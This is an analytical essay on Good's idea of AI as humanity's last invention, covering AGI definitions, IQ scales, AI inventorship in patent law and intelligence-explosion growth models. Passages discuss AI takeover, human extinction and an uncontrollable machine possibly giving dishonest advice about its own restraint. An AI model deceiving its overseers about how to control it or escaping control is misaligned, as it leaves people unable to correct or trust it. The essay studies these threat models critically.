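# General AI as humanity's last invention, and whether people would notice the world changing

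## The claim and the terms it uses

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Because inventing is an intellectual task, several writers have concluded that general AI could do it too, and would be the last invention people need to make. The mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. Later writers suggested that people would then watch technology change without taking part in it, miss much of the change, and slowly stop understanding the world they live in.

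Each of these ideas could be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality. But they usually appear together, often in the same paragraph, so a reader convinced by the first can easily accept the rest.

### General AI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, where it meant systems that could learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were built. Neither source included a test for AGI, and people now use the term loosely for many kinds of capable systems.

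In the Google DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues propose a test based on ten faculties of human cognition: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI system unseen tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system beats. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten components, which it takes from a standard psychological model of human abilities. Each component counts for 10% of the total score.

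Both schemes leave open which people a machine should be compared with, and this matters for invention. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a "human-level" verdict depends on the benchmark and on the human sample, which is often Western and well educated. A system that scored above the median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties would match half of a sample of ordinary adults, most of whom have never invented anything. To take over invention, it would have to match the unusual people who do invent. The last-invention argument therefore needs the demanding reading of "any task a person can do", which includes tasks that only the best chemists or engineers can manage. Burnell and colleagues also decline to list creativity as a separate faculty, because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and score it objectively. They cover parts of it under flexible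 thinking, knowledge and problem solving, so people could still disagree about whether a system with an excellent profile can invent.

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, a higher standard than general AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and his definition includes scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. Good's term, "ultraintelligent machine", means much the same.

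An intelligence explosion is a process, rather than a level of ability like general AI or superintelligence. In this feedback loop, AI improves AI, each better system speeds up work on its successor, and years of progress take months or less. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system, as an illustration. It played the board game Go against itself millions of times and within days surpassed earlier versions that had already beaten the best human players. The comparison is only partial because the rules of Go provided a clear measure of improvement, and the system did not rewrite the learning procedure its human designers had written. A real explosion would need AI that also improves the procedure, in areas where success is harder to recognise.

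Superintelligence could also arrive slowly. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) distinguishes a slow takeoff, in which AI passes gradually from below human level to above it, from a fast takeoff, in which progress accelerates after reaching a critical mass near human level. The last-invention argument works with either, because AI could take over inventing without speeding it up. Speed matters more for the later question of whether people could keep track of what was happening.

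### Five premises

Written out in full, the combined argument goes like this:

1. General AI can do all the intellectual work that invention needs.
2. It will then do that work better or more cheaply than people, so people stop inventing.
3. People who no longer invent become observers of change.
4. They fail to notice or understand much of the change.
5. What they do not notice or understand, they cannot correct.

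The first two premises make up the last-invention claim. The first is that people will not need to invent anything more after general AI or superintelligence, and the second is that they will not do so. The second does not follow from the first, since people keep doing many things that machines do better. For example, people still play in chess clubs, although engines have been able to beat every grandmaster for years.

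Premise 3 has the bigger gap. In this argument, a passive observer is someone affected by a change who does not make or direct it and cannot stop it. The last-invention claim is only about making. Even if it is entirely true, and machines design every new drug and engine from now on, it leaves open who decides which drugs to look for, who pays and who may forbid the sale of the results. Most people alive today have never invented anything, but they can still refuse to buy a technology, vote on it, sue over it or object to it at planning meetings. A health ministry can ban a drug that nobody on its staff could have designed. Jeremy Foote, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, makes the same point about AI, writing that people "need not be passive observers" of its harmful effects and can look for chances to steer it.

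Premise 3 could still be true. People might lose their means of directing technology along with the job of inventing it, for instance because governments and companies no longer depended on their work. But supporting that claim would require evidence about wages, taxes and votes, which demonstrations of a machine's ability to invent don't provide.

Making something and understanding it are plainly related, but either can happen without the other, so people who only watch machines invent can still understand what they see. Astronomers have never made or moved a star, and they understand stars rather well. People with no inventing left to do might have more time to study what the machines were producing. People can also make things they do not understand. Bayer had sold aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain.

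Premise 4 also combines two separate failures, failing to notice a change and failing to understand it. Noticing a change means being aware that it has happened. Understanding something means being able to say why it works and what would happen if someone altered it, which is more than being able to use it or knowing that it is correct. A commuter notices at once that the ticket barriers have gone, but may have no idea how the new system calculates the fare. An engineer who understands face-recognition software thoroughly may still fail to notice how many shops on the way home have installed it.

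The distinction between noticing a change and understanding it also applies to premise 5. A patient who notices a rash can stop taking a drug without knowing how the drug works. People nearly always have to notice a problem to correct it deliberately, but they need to understand it mainly when stopping is not enough and someone has to make a repair or choose a replacement. Premise 5 is therefore much stronger for changes that nobody notices than for changes that people notice but cannot explain.

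Writers on the subject tend not to distinguish between losing control and failing to notice change. Day, Jackson and Cascio are among the contributors to *The Essays* who fear that people will become "passive passengers" in their own lives, dependent on "mostly invisible tech". These are separate fears, because people could see how technology was changing their lives and still have no control over it.

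### A text that joins the premises

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, begin with Good's idea of a last invention and Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. If AI does end humanity, they expect it to happen through obsolescence, with machines replacing people gradually and without violence. They write that progress in AI reveals "a growing fracture between what humanity can do and what it understands", an idea they connect with the philosopher Günther Anders. They close by imagining people who observe the new intelligence "with interest" as it emerges.

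To support the claim that people would miss the change, they cite Bartlett's remark that humans cannot comprehend the exponential function, and Daniel Kahneman on the habit of extrapolating in straight lines. Those are reasons to expect bad forecasts, but someone who forecasts badly may still notice a change once it has arrived.

They observe that the engineers behind systems like ChatGPT do not know precisely how the networks produce their answers. This is a fair point, but they treat it as a sign that the self-improving stage of Good's explosion "appears to have already been reached". Yet shortly afterwards they write that no present architecture shows a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. A system can be opaque to its makers and still be unable to improve itself.

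They give no argument for the step from inventing to observing. In fact, they present humanity with a choice between limiting its own technology and continuing to delegate to machines, and only people who still direct events have such a choice. They say they don't know how the replacement would come about, and they are right that the lack of evidence doesn't show it won't happen, but it doesn't show that it will either.

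*Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) gets a little further on this step because it describes a mechanism. People supply the data from which AI systems learn, the systems come to need less of it, and people end up as passive recipients of products they no longer help to shape. But this covers only the influence people have as a source of data, and they can also shape products as customers, voters and owners.

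### Why an IQ of 1000 measures nothing

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also put numbers on the gap between people and machines. They write that humans remain competitors to a machine with an IQ of 200, but that at 1000 "we become invisible". The way psychologists produce IQ scores shows why these figures are not a calculation.

IQ was originally a quotient. In 1912 William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, according to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*. The result was multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 200. Test makers later replaced the quotient with a ranking. They give the test to a large sample, rank the raw scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve centred on 100, usually with a standard deviation of 15 points. *Reducing the Bias of Norm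 Scores in Non-Representative Samples* simulates this with a 31-item test and age groups of about 11,000 people each. In a group of that size, the top scorer gets an IQ of roughly 158, whether they beat the runner-up by one item or by ten.

On such a scale, a score of 1000 is (1000 − 100) / 15 = 60 standard deviations above the average. If the bell curve held that far out, about one person in 10<sup>784</sup> would reach it, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even a score of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, which is nine times the present population of the Earth. No test maker can rank anybody against a sample of that size, so these scores have no empirical basis.

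Multiplying IQ scores is not valid either. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people without measuring the distances between them, like finishing places in a race. A standard deviation describes how widely one group's scores spread, and is not a fixed amount of intelligence in the way that a kelvin is a fixed amount of temperature. The step from 65 to 80 therefore need not equal the step from 100 to 115, and a score of 1000 would not mean ten times as much intelligence as a score of 100.

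Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, notes that IQ test norms come from human test-takers, that developers can build a system specifically for IQ puzzles, and that a model's training data may include similar puzzles. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

*Superintelligence FAQ* also uses a made-up IQ scale, with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30 and Einstein at 200, but warns in capital letters that IQ does not work that way. Such a scale is harmless as an illustration but misleading when a writer takes a threshold from it. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane concede that IQ leaves out several forms of intelligence, but a broader test with the same kind of scoring would have the same problem. DeepMind's percentiles partly share this problem, because they could show that a system had outperformed everyone in the sample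 but not by how much.

Even with a proper unit for intelligence, a further argument would have to connect intelligence with power over events. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to taking that connection for granted. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that gave humans their dominance. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect.

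### What AI can do in December 2026

The work AI systems have done is a better guide than any score, and the most striking recent work is in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, report that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, that OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, and that the company published hundreds of answers to other open questions in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*,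 reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and that he called it unreadable. The Lean community has "full confidence" that the proof is correct, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). These results strongly support premise 1 in mathematics, where no laboratory is needed and a computer can check the answer. They lend less support to premise 3, because by Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

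## Three meanings of "last invention"

Good wrote about machines taking over invention at least three times between 1959 and 1965, and his claim changed each time. The phrase "last invention" appears only in the 1965 text. Since then, writers have used it for three claims: that people will no longer need to invent anything, that they will stop inventing, and that they will be dead.

### What Good wrote

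Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network, and IBM published the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of it is about neurons and wiring, but near the end Good supposes that somebody builds a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and uses it to design a better one. In his scenario, an "explosion" follows, people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and nobody has to work any more. He thought the result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on what the machines did, so the main thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

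He expected the change to be abrupt. A mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size, and very soon after that there would be many excellent ones. He valued simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would arrive in 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

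By 1962 Good had settled on 1978 as the date. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his chapter in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, describes machines that tackle the hardest problems of science while medicine makes "giant strides every month". At that point "human scientists might have to take a back seat", but people in general keep a good deal of authority. Robots take orders from people, and the machines offer political and economic suggestions, partly to deal with the unemployment and overpopulation they have caused. Good wanted a single machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

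He admitted that he might be wrong, since machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, and the best hope for explosive progress would be to breed human geniuses. He thought there was probably no ceiling. An editor of the anthology suggested in a note that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields because they could draw on experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, has since lost credibility, but the objection doesn't depend on it. For example, someone designing a more comfortable artificial leg may learn things from wearing it that are difficult to write down.

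*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous passage about the last invention. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argues that the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concludes that the first such machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

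People often drop Good's condition that the machine be docile. Barrat complains about this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, and one online page of Good's quotations puts a full stop after "make". The omission is partly excusable, because Good also dropped the condition in the conclusions of the same paper, where he writes that an ultraintelligent machine will more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century and will be the last invention people need make.

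The argument needs the condition. If people could not control the machine, they would still need to invent a way of controlling it. Good's solution is for the machine to supply that invention too. But people would then be relying on the machine's own advice about how to restrain it. That advice is worthless unless the machine gives it honestly, and if it does, people have already solved much of the control problem. Good does not explain how anyone would tell whether the machine was being honest.

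Good opens the paper with a different and more urgent claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He barely argues for it beyond remarking that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat, who interviewed Good's friends after his death, connects the line with the nuclear arms race and the other dangers of the time. He thinks Good's experience of wartime computers had shown him that machines could rescue people from a mortal threat. This plausibly explains why Good believed the claim, but it is weak support for it, since a computer that breaks codes does not choose its own aims.

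Good was also less confident than his opening line suggests. A few paragraphs later he writes that the machine would be worth far more than the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". He then suggests a value of a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses. One bad possibility he lists is that the human race becomes redundant.

He seems to have become more pessimistic with age. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked for a biographical note. According to Barrat, Good wrote in it that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend. Because Good only suspected this and gave one reason in a sentence, the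 note is better evidence of what he came to believe than of what will happen.

All the dates Good predicted for an ultraintelligent machine have passed, but his 1965 claim is about what would follow if someone built one, so the delay does not refute it. He was more accurate about method. He expected the first such machine to use a very large artificial neural network and to learn partly by reinforcement, and today's leading AI systems do both.

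### What each reading requires

The first reading, which Good stated in 1965, is that people will not *need* to invent anything more. Bostrom shares this reading in his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make, because it would be far better than people at research and development. He also quotes Good's sentence in *Superintelligence*, including its condition about docility, in a passage that the reading service Bookmate reproduces.

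This reading is true only if machines can do all the inventing people need and people get the benefit. If the owners of a machine that could design any medicine kept the designs to themselves, everyone else would have as much reason to invent medicines as before. Good doesn't specify what people need inventions for, and the claim is easier to defend if it covers food, health and safety than if it covers everything anyone might want.

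Good's claim also differs from the popular version, in which general AI is the last invention, because he was writing about a machine far beyond the cleverest person. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good accepted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that for double the money its builders could probably have an ultraintelligent one. The popular version depends on this guess, or on some other reason to think that human-level machines would soon be better or cheaper than human inventors.

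The second reading is that people *will* not invent anything more. A single later human invention would refute the literal claim. A more reasonable version would cover only inventions that make a difference to science or the economy. Good comes closest to this in 1959, when he predicts that people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. His 1965 statement that later machines "will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines" covers only the design of machines.

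This reading depends on facts about people as well as machines, such as what inventors earn, who funds them and whether they enjoy the work. It could be true even if the first reading were false. Suppose companies found that AI produced slightly worse inventions than their engineers did, at a hundredth of the price. They might close their laboratories, and after a generation few people would know how to invent, even though human inventors were still needed.

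On the third reading, the machine is the last invention because people do not survive it. Barrat thinks this is where things are heading. When he paraphrases Good, he uses the first reading and describes machines meeting all of humanity's needs, but he ends the extract by writing that he and the older Good both believed the intelligence explosion "wouldn't end well". His book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. Bostrom treats extinction as a serious danger if nobody works out how to control a superintelligence, but does not claim that it is certain. Good considered extinction one of two possible outcomes in 1959, and apparently thought it the likelier one by 1998.

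The third reading assumes very little about how well machines can invent. A machine that could design a lethal virus but not a better bicycle would be enough, and so would a virus that people had designed without any AI. But the reading does require a reason to expect the machine, or somebody using it, to kill everyone, and an argument that machines will be excellent inventors does not provide one. A writer who means "last invention" in this sense can describe people passively watching technology change around them for a while, but not for centuries, because nobody would be left to watch.

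### Who counts as the inventor

Whether people have stopped inventing also depends on what counts as inventing. Patent law is a useful test, because patent offices and courts have had to decide who invented a particular thing, and some have recently had to do so in cases involving AI.

When a person sets a problem and an AI system solves it, the solution has an inventor under US patent law only if a human being conceived it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explained this to its examiners in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025. Conceiving an invention means having "a particular solution to the problem at hand, not just a general goal". The idea has to be clear enough that someone of ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research or experiment. So a person who asks an AI system for a cancer drug, and gets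 one, has not invented the drug by asking. Legally, the AI system hasn't invented it either, because the USPTO classes AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment and software. Unless a person did more, the drug has no inventor and nobody can validly patent it.

Mathematicians make the same distinction. Henri Poincaré posed his conjecture in 1904, and Grigori Perelman received the credit for proving it about a century later.

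This line is hard to apply in practice. The USPTO accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools of the person who conceived the invention. But someone who studies a machine's answer carefully will also end up with a specific and complete idea of it, and could describe it in detail. Inventorship depends on whether they conceived the invention or only learned about it, and the USPTO gives no worked examples. Its earlier guidance, from February 2024, used a test for joint inventors based on how significant the person's contribution was. The USPTO now says that this test applies only between people, since a machine cannot be a joint inventor. Rich and Borella (2025) think the law itself has not changed. They compare the new guidance to a sports league telling its referees to apply the same rules with a different emphasis, which here favours granting patents.

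Courts may see it differently. The guidance does not bind judges, who have not yet ruled on its approach, according to advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody summarised by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). The firm's lawyers expect defendants in patent cases to argue that no human made the invention, and they suggest that companies keep records of their prompts. A prompt that gives an AI system the genetic data of patients with a particular cancer, and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions, would help to show that a person was in charge. If the prompt merely asks for every possible therapy in a mass of cancer data, the company would need to show that people did creative work afterwards in selecting or testing the results.

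Under the American rule, inventing means devising the solution, and this seems the right meaning for the last-invention claim too. If choosing a problem also counted as inventing, people would remain inventors for as long as they gave machines any instructions, and the claim would be false for an uninteresting reason. Under the narrower meaning, people could stop inventing and still choose every problem that machines worked on.

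In a harder case, the machine picks the problem too and a person only approves the result. Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, says this has already happened. In 2018 he applied for British patents on a food or drink container and an emergency light beacon, and said that DABUS, a machine he owned, had invented both. He said that he had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem or trained it on any special data, and that it had identified the novelty of its own ideas.

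Thaler lost in most countries. In the United States, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held in August 2022 that an inventor must be a natural person, according to Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Inside Global Tech's *Federal Circuit rules that under the Patent Act an inventor must be* (2022) notes that the court left open whether AI can contribute to the conception of an invention. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under the British statute in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office doesn't examine who the inventor was, according to IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025). A single Australian judge also sided with Thaler, but a larger bench of the same court reversed the decision.

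These cases leave open whether machines can invent, and whether DABUS did. Nobody investigated whether DABUS had come up with the container and the beacon. The UK Supreme Court assumed that it had, because the patent office had no power to question Thaler's account, and then decided that a machine could not be an inventor under the statute. The judges added that the result "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

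Two days after that judgment, Thaler named himself as the inventor on a related application. He lost again in the High Court of England and Wales, in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). The paperwork still stated that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously, so the judge found his claim to be the inventor "obviously defective". The judge also describes German and Swiss rulings that accepted Thaler as the inventor on much the same facts. The German ruling accepted a form stating that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The Swiss ruling found that he qualified because he had supplied data and training and had recognised the output as an invention. If the Swiss court is right, a person who does little more than train a machine and notice that it has produced something good is still inventing, and the last human invention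 could be a very long way off.

Thaler also complained that he was being penalized for his honesty. He argued that the patent office would not have objected to an applicant who kept quiet about the AI and named himself as the inventor, which the High Court judge called "no doubt correct". The USPTO likewise presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. This makes patent records nearly useless for testing the second reading. Even if machines did all the world's inventing from tomorrow, companies would still have a strong reason to name employees as inventors, and the number of human inventors on record might hardly fall.

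Finally, people might go on inventing for pleasure after machines had become better at it. This would be consistent with the first reading, since nobody would need the results. It would refute the second only if they produced something new. A patentable invention has to be new to the world, and a hobbyist who spent a year on a folding bicycle might find that a machine had already published the same design. Barrat reports that Good, as a boy, worked out the existence of irrational numbers, more than two thousand years after the Greeks, and rediscovered mathematical induction before he was fourteen. He had discovered both for himself, but neither was new to mathematics. A hobbyist could, however, make something that no machine had designed, such as a device for one neighbour's awkward gate, and that would be a new human invention, even if an unimportant one.

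## Whether invention can pass from people to machines

Good expected machines to take over invention by first taking over the design of better machines. Most people who make the argument today still start there, and most of the evidence comes from AI research. But for the last-invention claim to come true, AI has to take over AI research, and the resulting AI has to take over invention in every other field, including those that require building prototypes or testing drugs on patients.

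Neither strictly needs an intelligence explosion, but one would bring the change much sooner and carry AI past human level to the level Good wrote about.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out premise by premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is a machine as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

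1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each premise is qualified with "before long, absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries for AI, within decades after that for AI+, and within years after that for AI++. A defeater is anything that stops the machines or their makers from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

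To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, one that people can improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning probably are extendible. If people reach human-level AI by such a method, they can improve the method further to reach AI+.

The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if a machine 10% more intelligent than its human designers can build one that is 10% more intelligent again, and this continues, machines will eventually be far more intelligent than people. But if each gain were half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), even an endless series of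 machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. Chalmers accepts that intelligence may not be measurable in percentages, and offers a version in which the machines amplify some narrower ability, such as programming, that goes along with the abilities people care about.

He offers little evidence for proportionality. He points out that Alan Turing was only fairly slightly more able than an average person but designed something enormously more significant, because he helped invent the computer. This suggests that a small increase in intelligence can sometimes lead to much greater inventions, but it doesn't show that the same would happen at every level above Turing's.

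### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this would require their intelligence to grow very fast for a long time, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to expect such growth.

Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas get harder to find. For decades, engineers doubled the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. According to a 2020 study by Charles Jones and three other economists, maintaining that rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research works the same way, each generation of machines will face harder problems than the one before, and its extra intelligence may only be enough to keep progress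 at the same rate.

He also argues that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and that chips, electricity and money are finite. He doubts, too, that intelligence grows as quickly as the resources put into it. Computing power rose exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs rose in closer to a straight line.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Whether progress in chess was slow depends on which of these one measures, and nobody has a unit of intelligence that would show which is right.

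One objection is that ideas get harder to find. Everyone in the debate agrees that they do, but the question is whether they get harder more quickly than AI gets better at finding them.

### The growth model

The usual model for this question comes from Jones, an economist at Stanford, who developed it to explain why economies with more and more researchers did not grow faster and faster. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given computer. A grows at the rate

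g = θR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

Here R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is below 1, growth slows down because the increasing difficulty of research outweighs the gain from more researchers.

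With λ = 1, and a first doubling that takes six months, the results are:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings, compared with the first | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 times as long | 24 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 times as long | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 7.3 times as long | 44 months |

Even at r = 0.8, software efficiency would double five times in less than four years, making software 32 times as efficient. An r below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion, but not rapid progress. At r = 1.2, the model implies that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first. That is impossible, so the model can only describe the period before software approaches some physical limit.

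Also, A measures efficiency, not intelligence. We can use the model to estimate when a company could run 32 times as many AI researchers, but not how much cleverer each could become.

To estimate r, researchers look at the past. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and r is then the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Thorstad's own example gives a surprising result here. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was around 5. Ideas got much harder to find, but nowhere near fast enough to cancel the gains. (Nobody should expect an explosion in chips on this basis, since a better chip still has to come out of a factory.)

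*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, applies this method to AI software, using estimates of how fast AI systems have become more efficient. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on an efficiency doubling time of six months for both training and running. The number of human researchers seems to have grown more slowly than efficiency, which puts r above 1. For example, if the number of researchers doubled every nine months, r would be 1.5.

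This calculation attributes all of the progress to researchers. But they also had far more computing power for experiments each year, and if that caused some of the progress, r on fixed hardware is lower. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that counting the researchers is also difficult, because counts of papers miss ideas that come from neighbouring fields or pass from universities to companies. According to the post, the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models leave a substantial chance that r is above 1, but they are uncertain enough that it could also be below 1.

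### The warning of September 2026

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, makes the most prominent case so far for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. It has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Their involvement shows that the idea has moved well beyond philosophy, but the strength of the case depends on its evidence.

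Some of that evidence concerns how much of the work AI already does. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. At OpenAI, AI systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Stan repeats some tentative extrapolations that AI could do research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

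Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that fully automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company could run as many copies of an automated researcher as its computers allow. Every copy would also improve whenever the underlying model did, whereas a newly hired human researcher needs time to learn the job.

In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the journalist 董 reports central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9, based on past data from three areas of AI research. If companies fully automated the research and returns stayed at similar levels, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

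The growth model gives a rough check on this. Suppose λ is 1 and software starts at a pace that would double it in six months. With r at 1.9, the pace rises tenfold in about 1.4 years, close to the published figure. With r at 1.2, it takes nearly four years. So the five-week case requires either an r near the top of the range or a faster start, which the millions of new AI researchers might provide. That case is a possible result of full automation, but the authors do not present it as a forecast. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they describe an explosion as far from certain.

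Other estimates are more moderate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Forethought's work, estimates that such an explosion, if it happens, has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one. The estimated chance of more than ten years of progress in one year is about 20%. The follow-up describes both figures as guesses.

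Ramez Naam, a technology writer and usually an optimist, thinks an intelligence explosion won't happen soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026), he calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, even with no people involved. One reason he gives is that companies already spend exponentially growing resources to keep progress at its present pace. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. The central estimates on the other side put the loop above the threshold for sustaining itself. Careful people differ so much on this that the data are not yet good enough to settle the question.

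### What could hold the loop back

A company can copy an AI researcher in seconds, but it can't copy the computers the researcher needs for experiments. Millions of AI researchers would have to share much the same machines that a few thousand people use now, so most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with more time to think might choose better experiments, or learn as much from small ones as from large ones.

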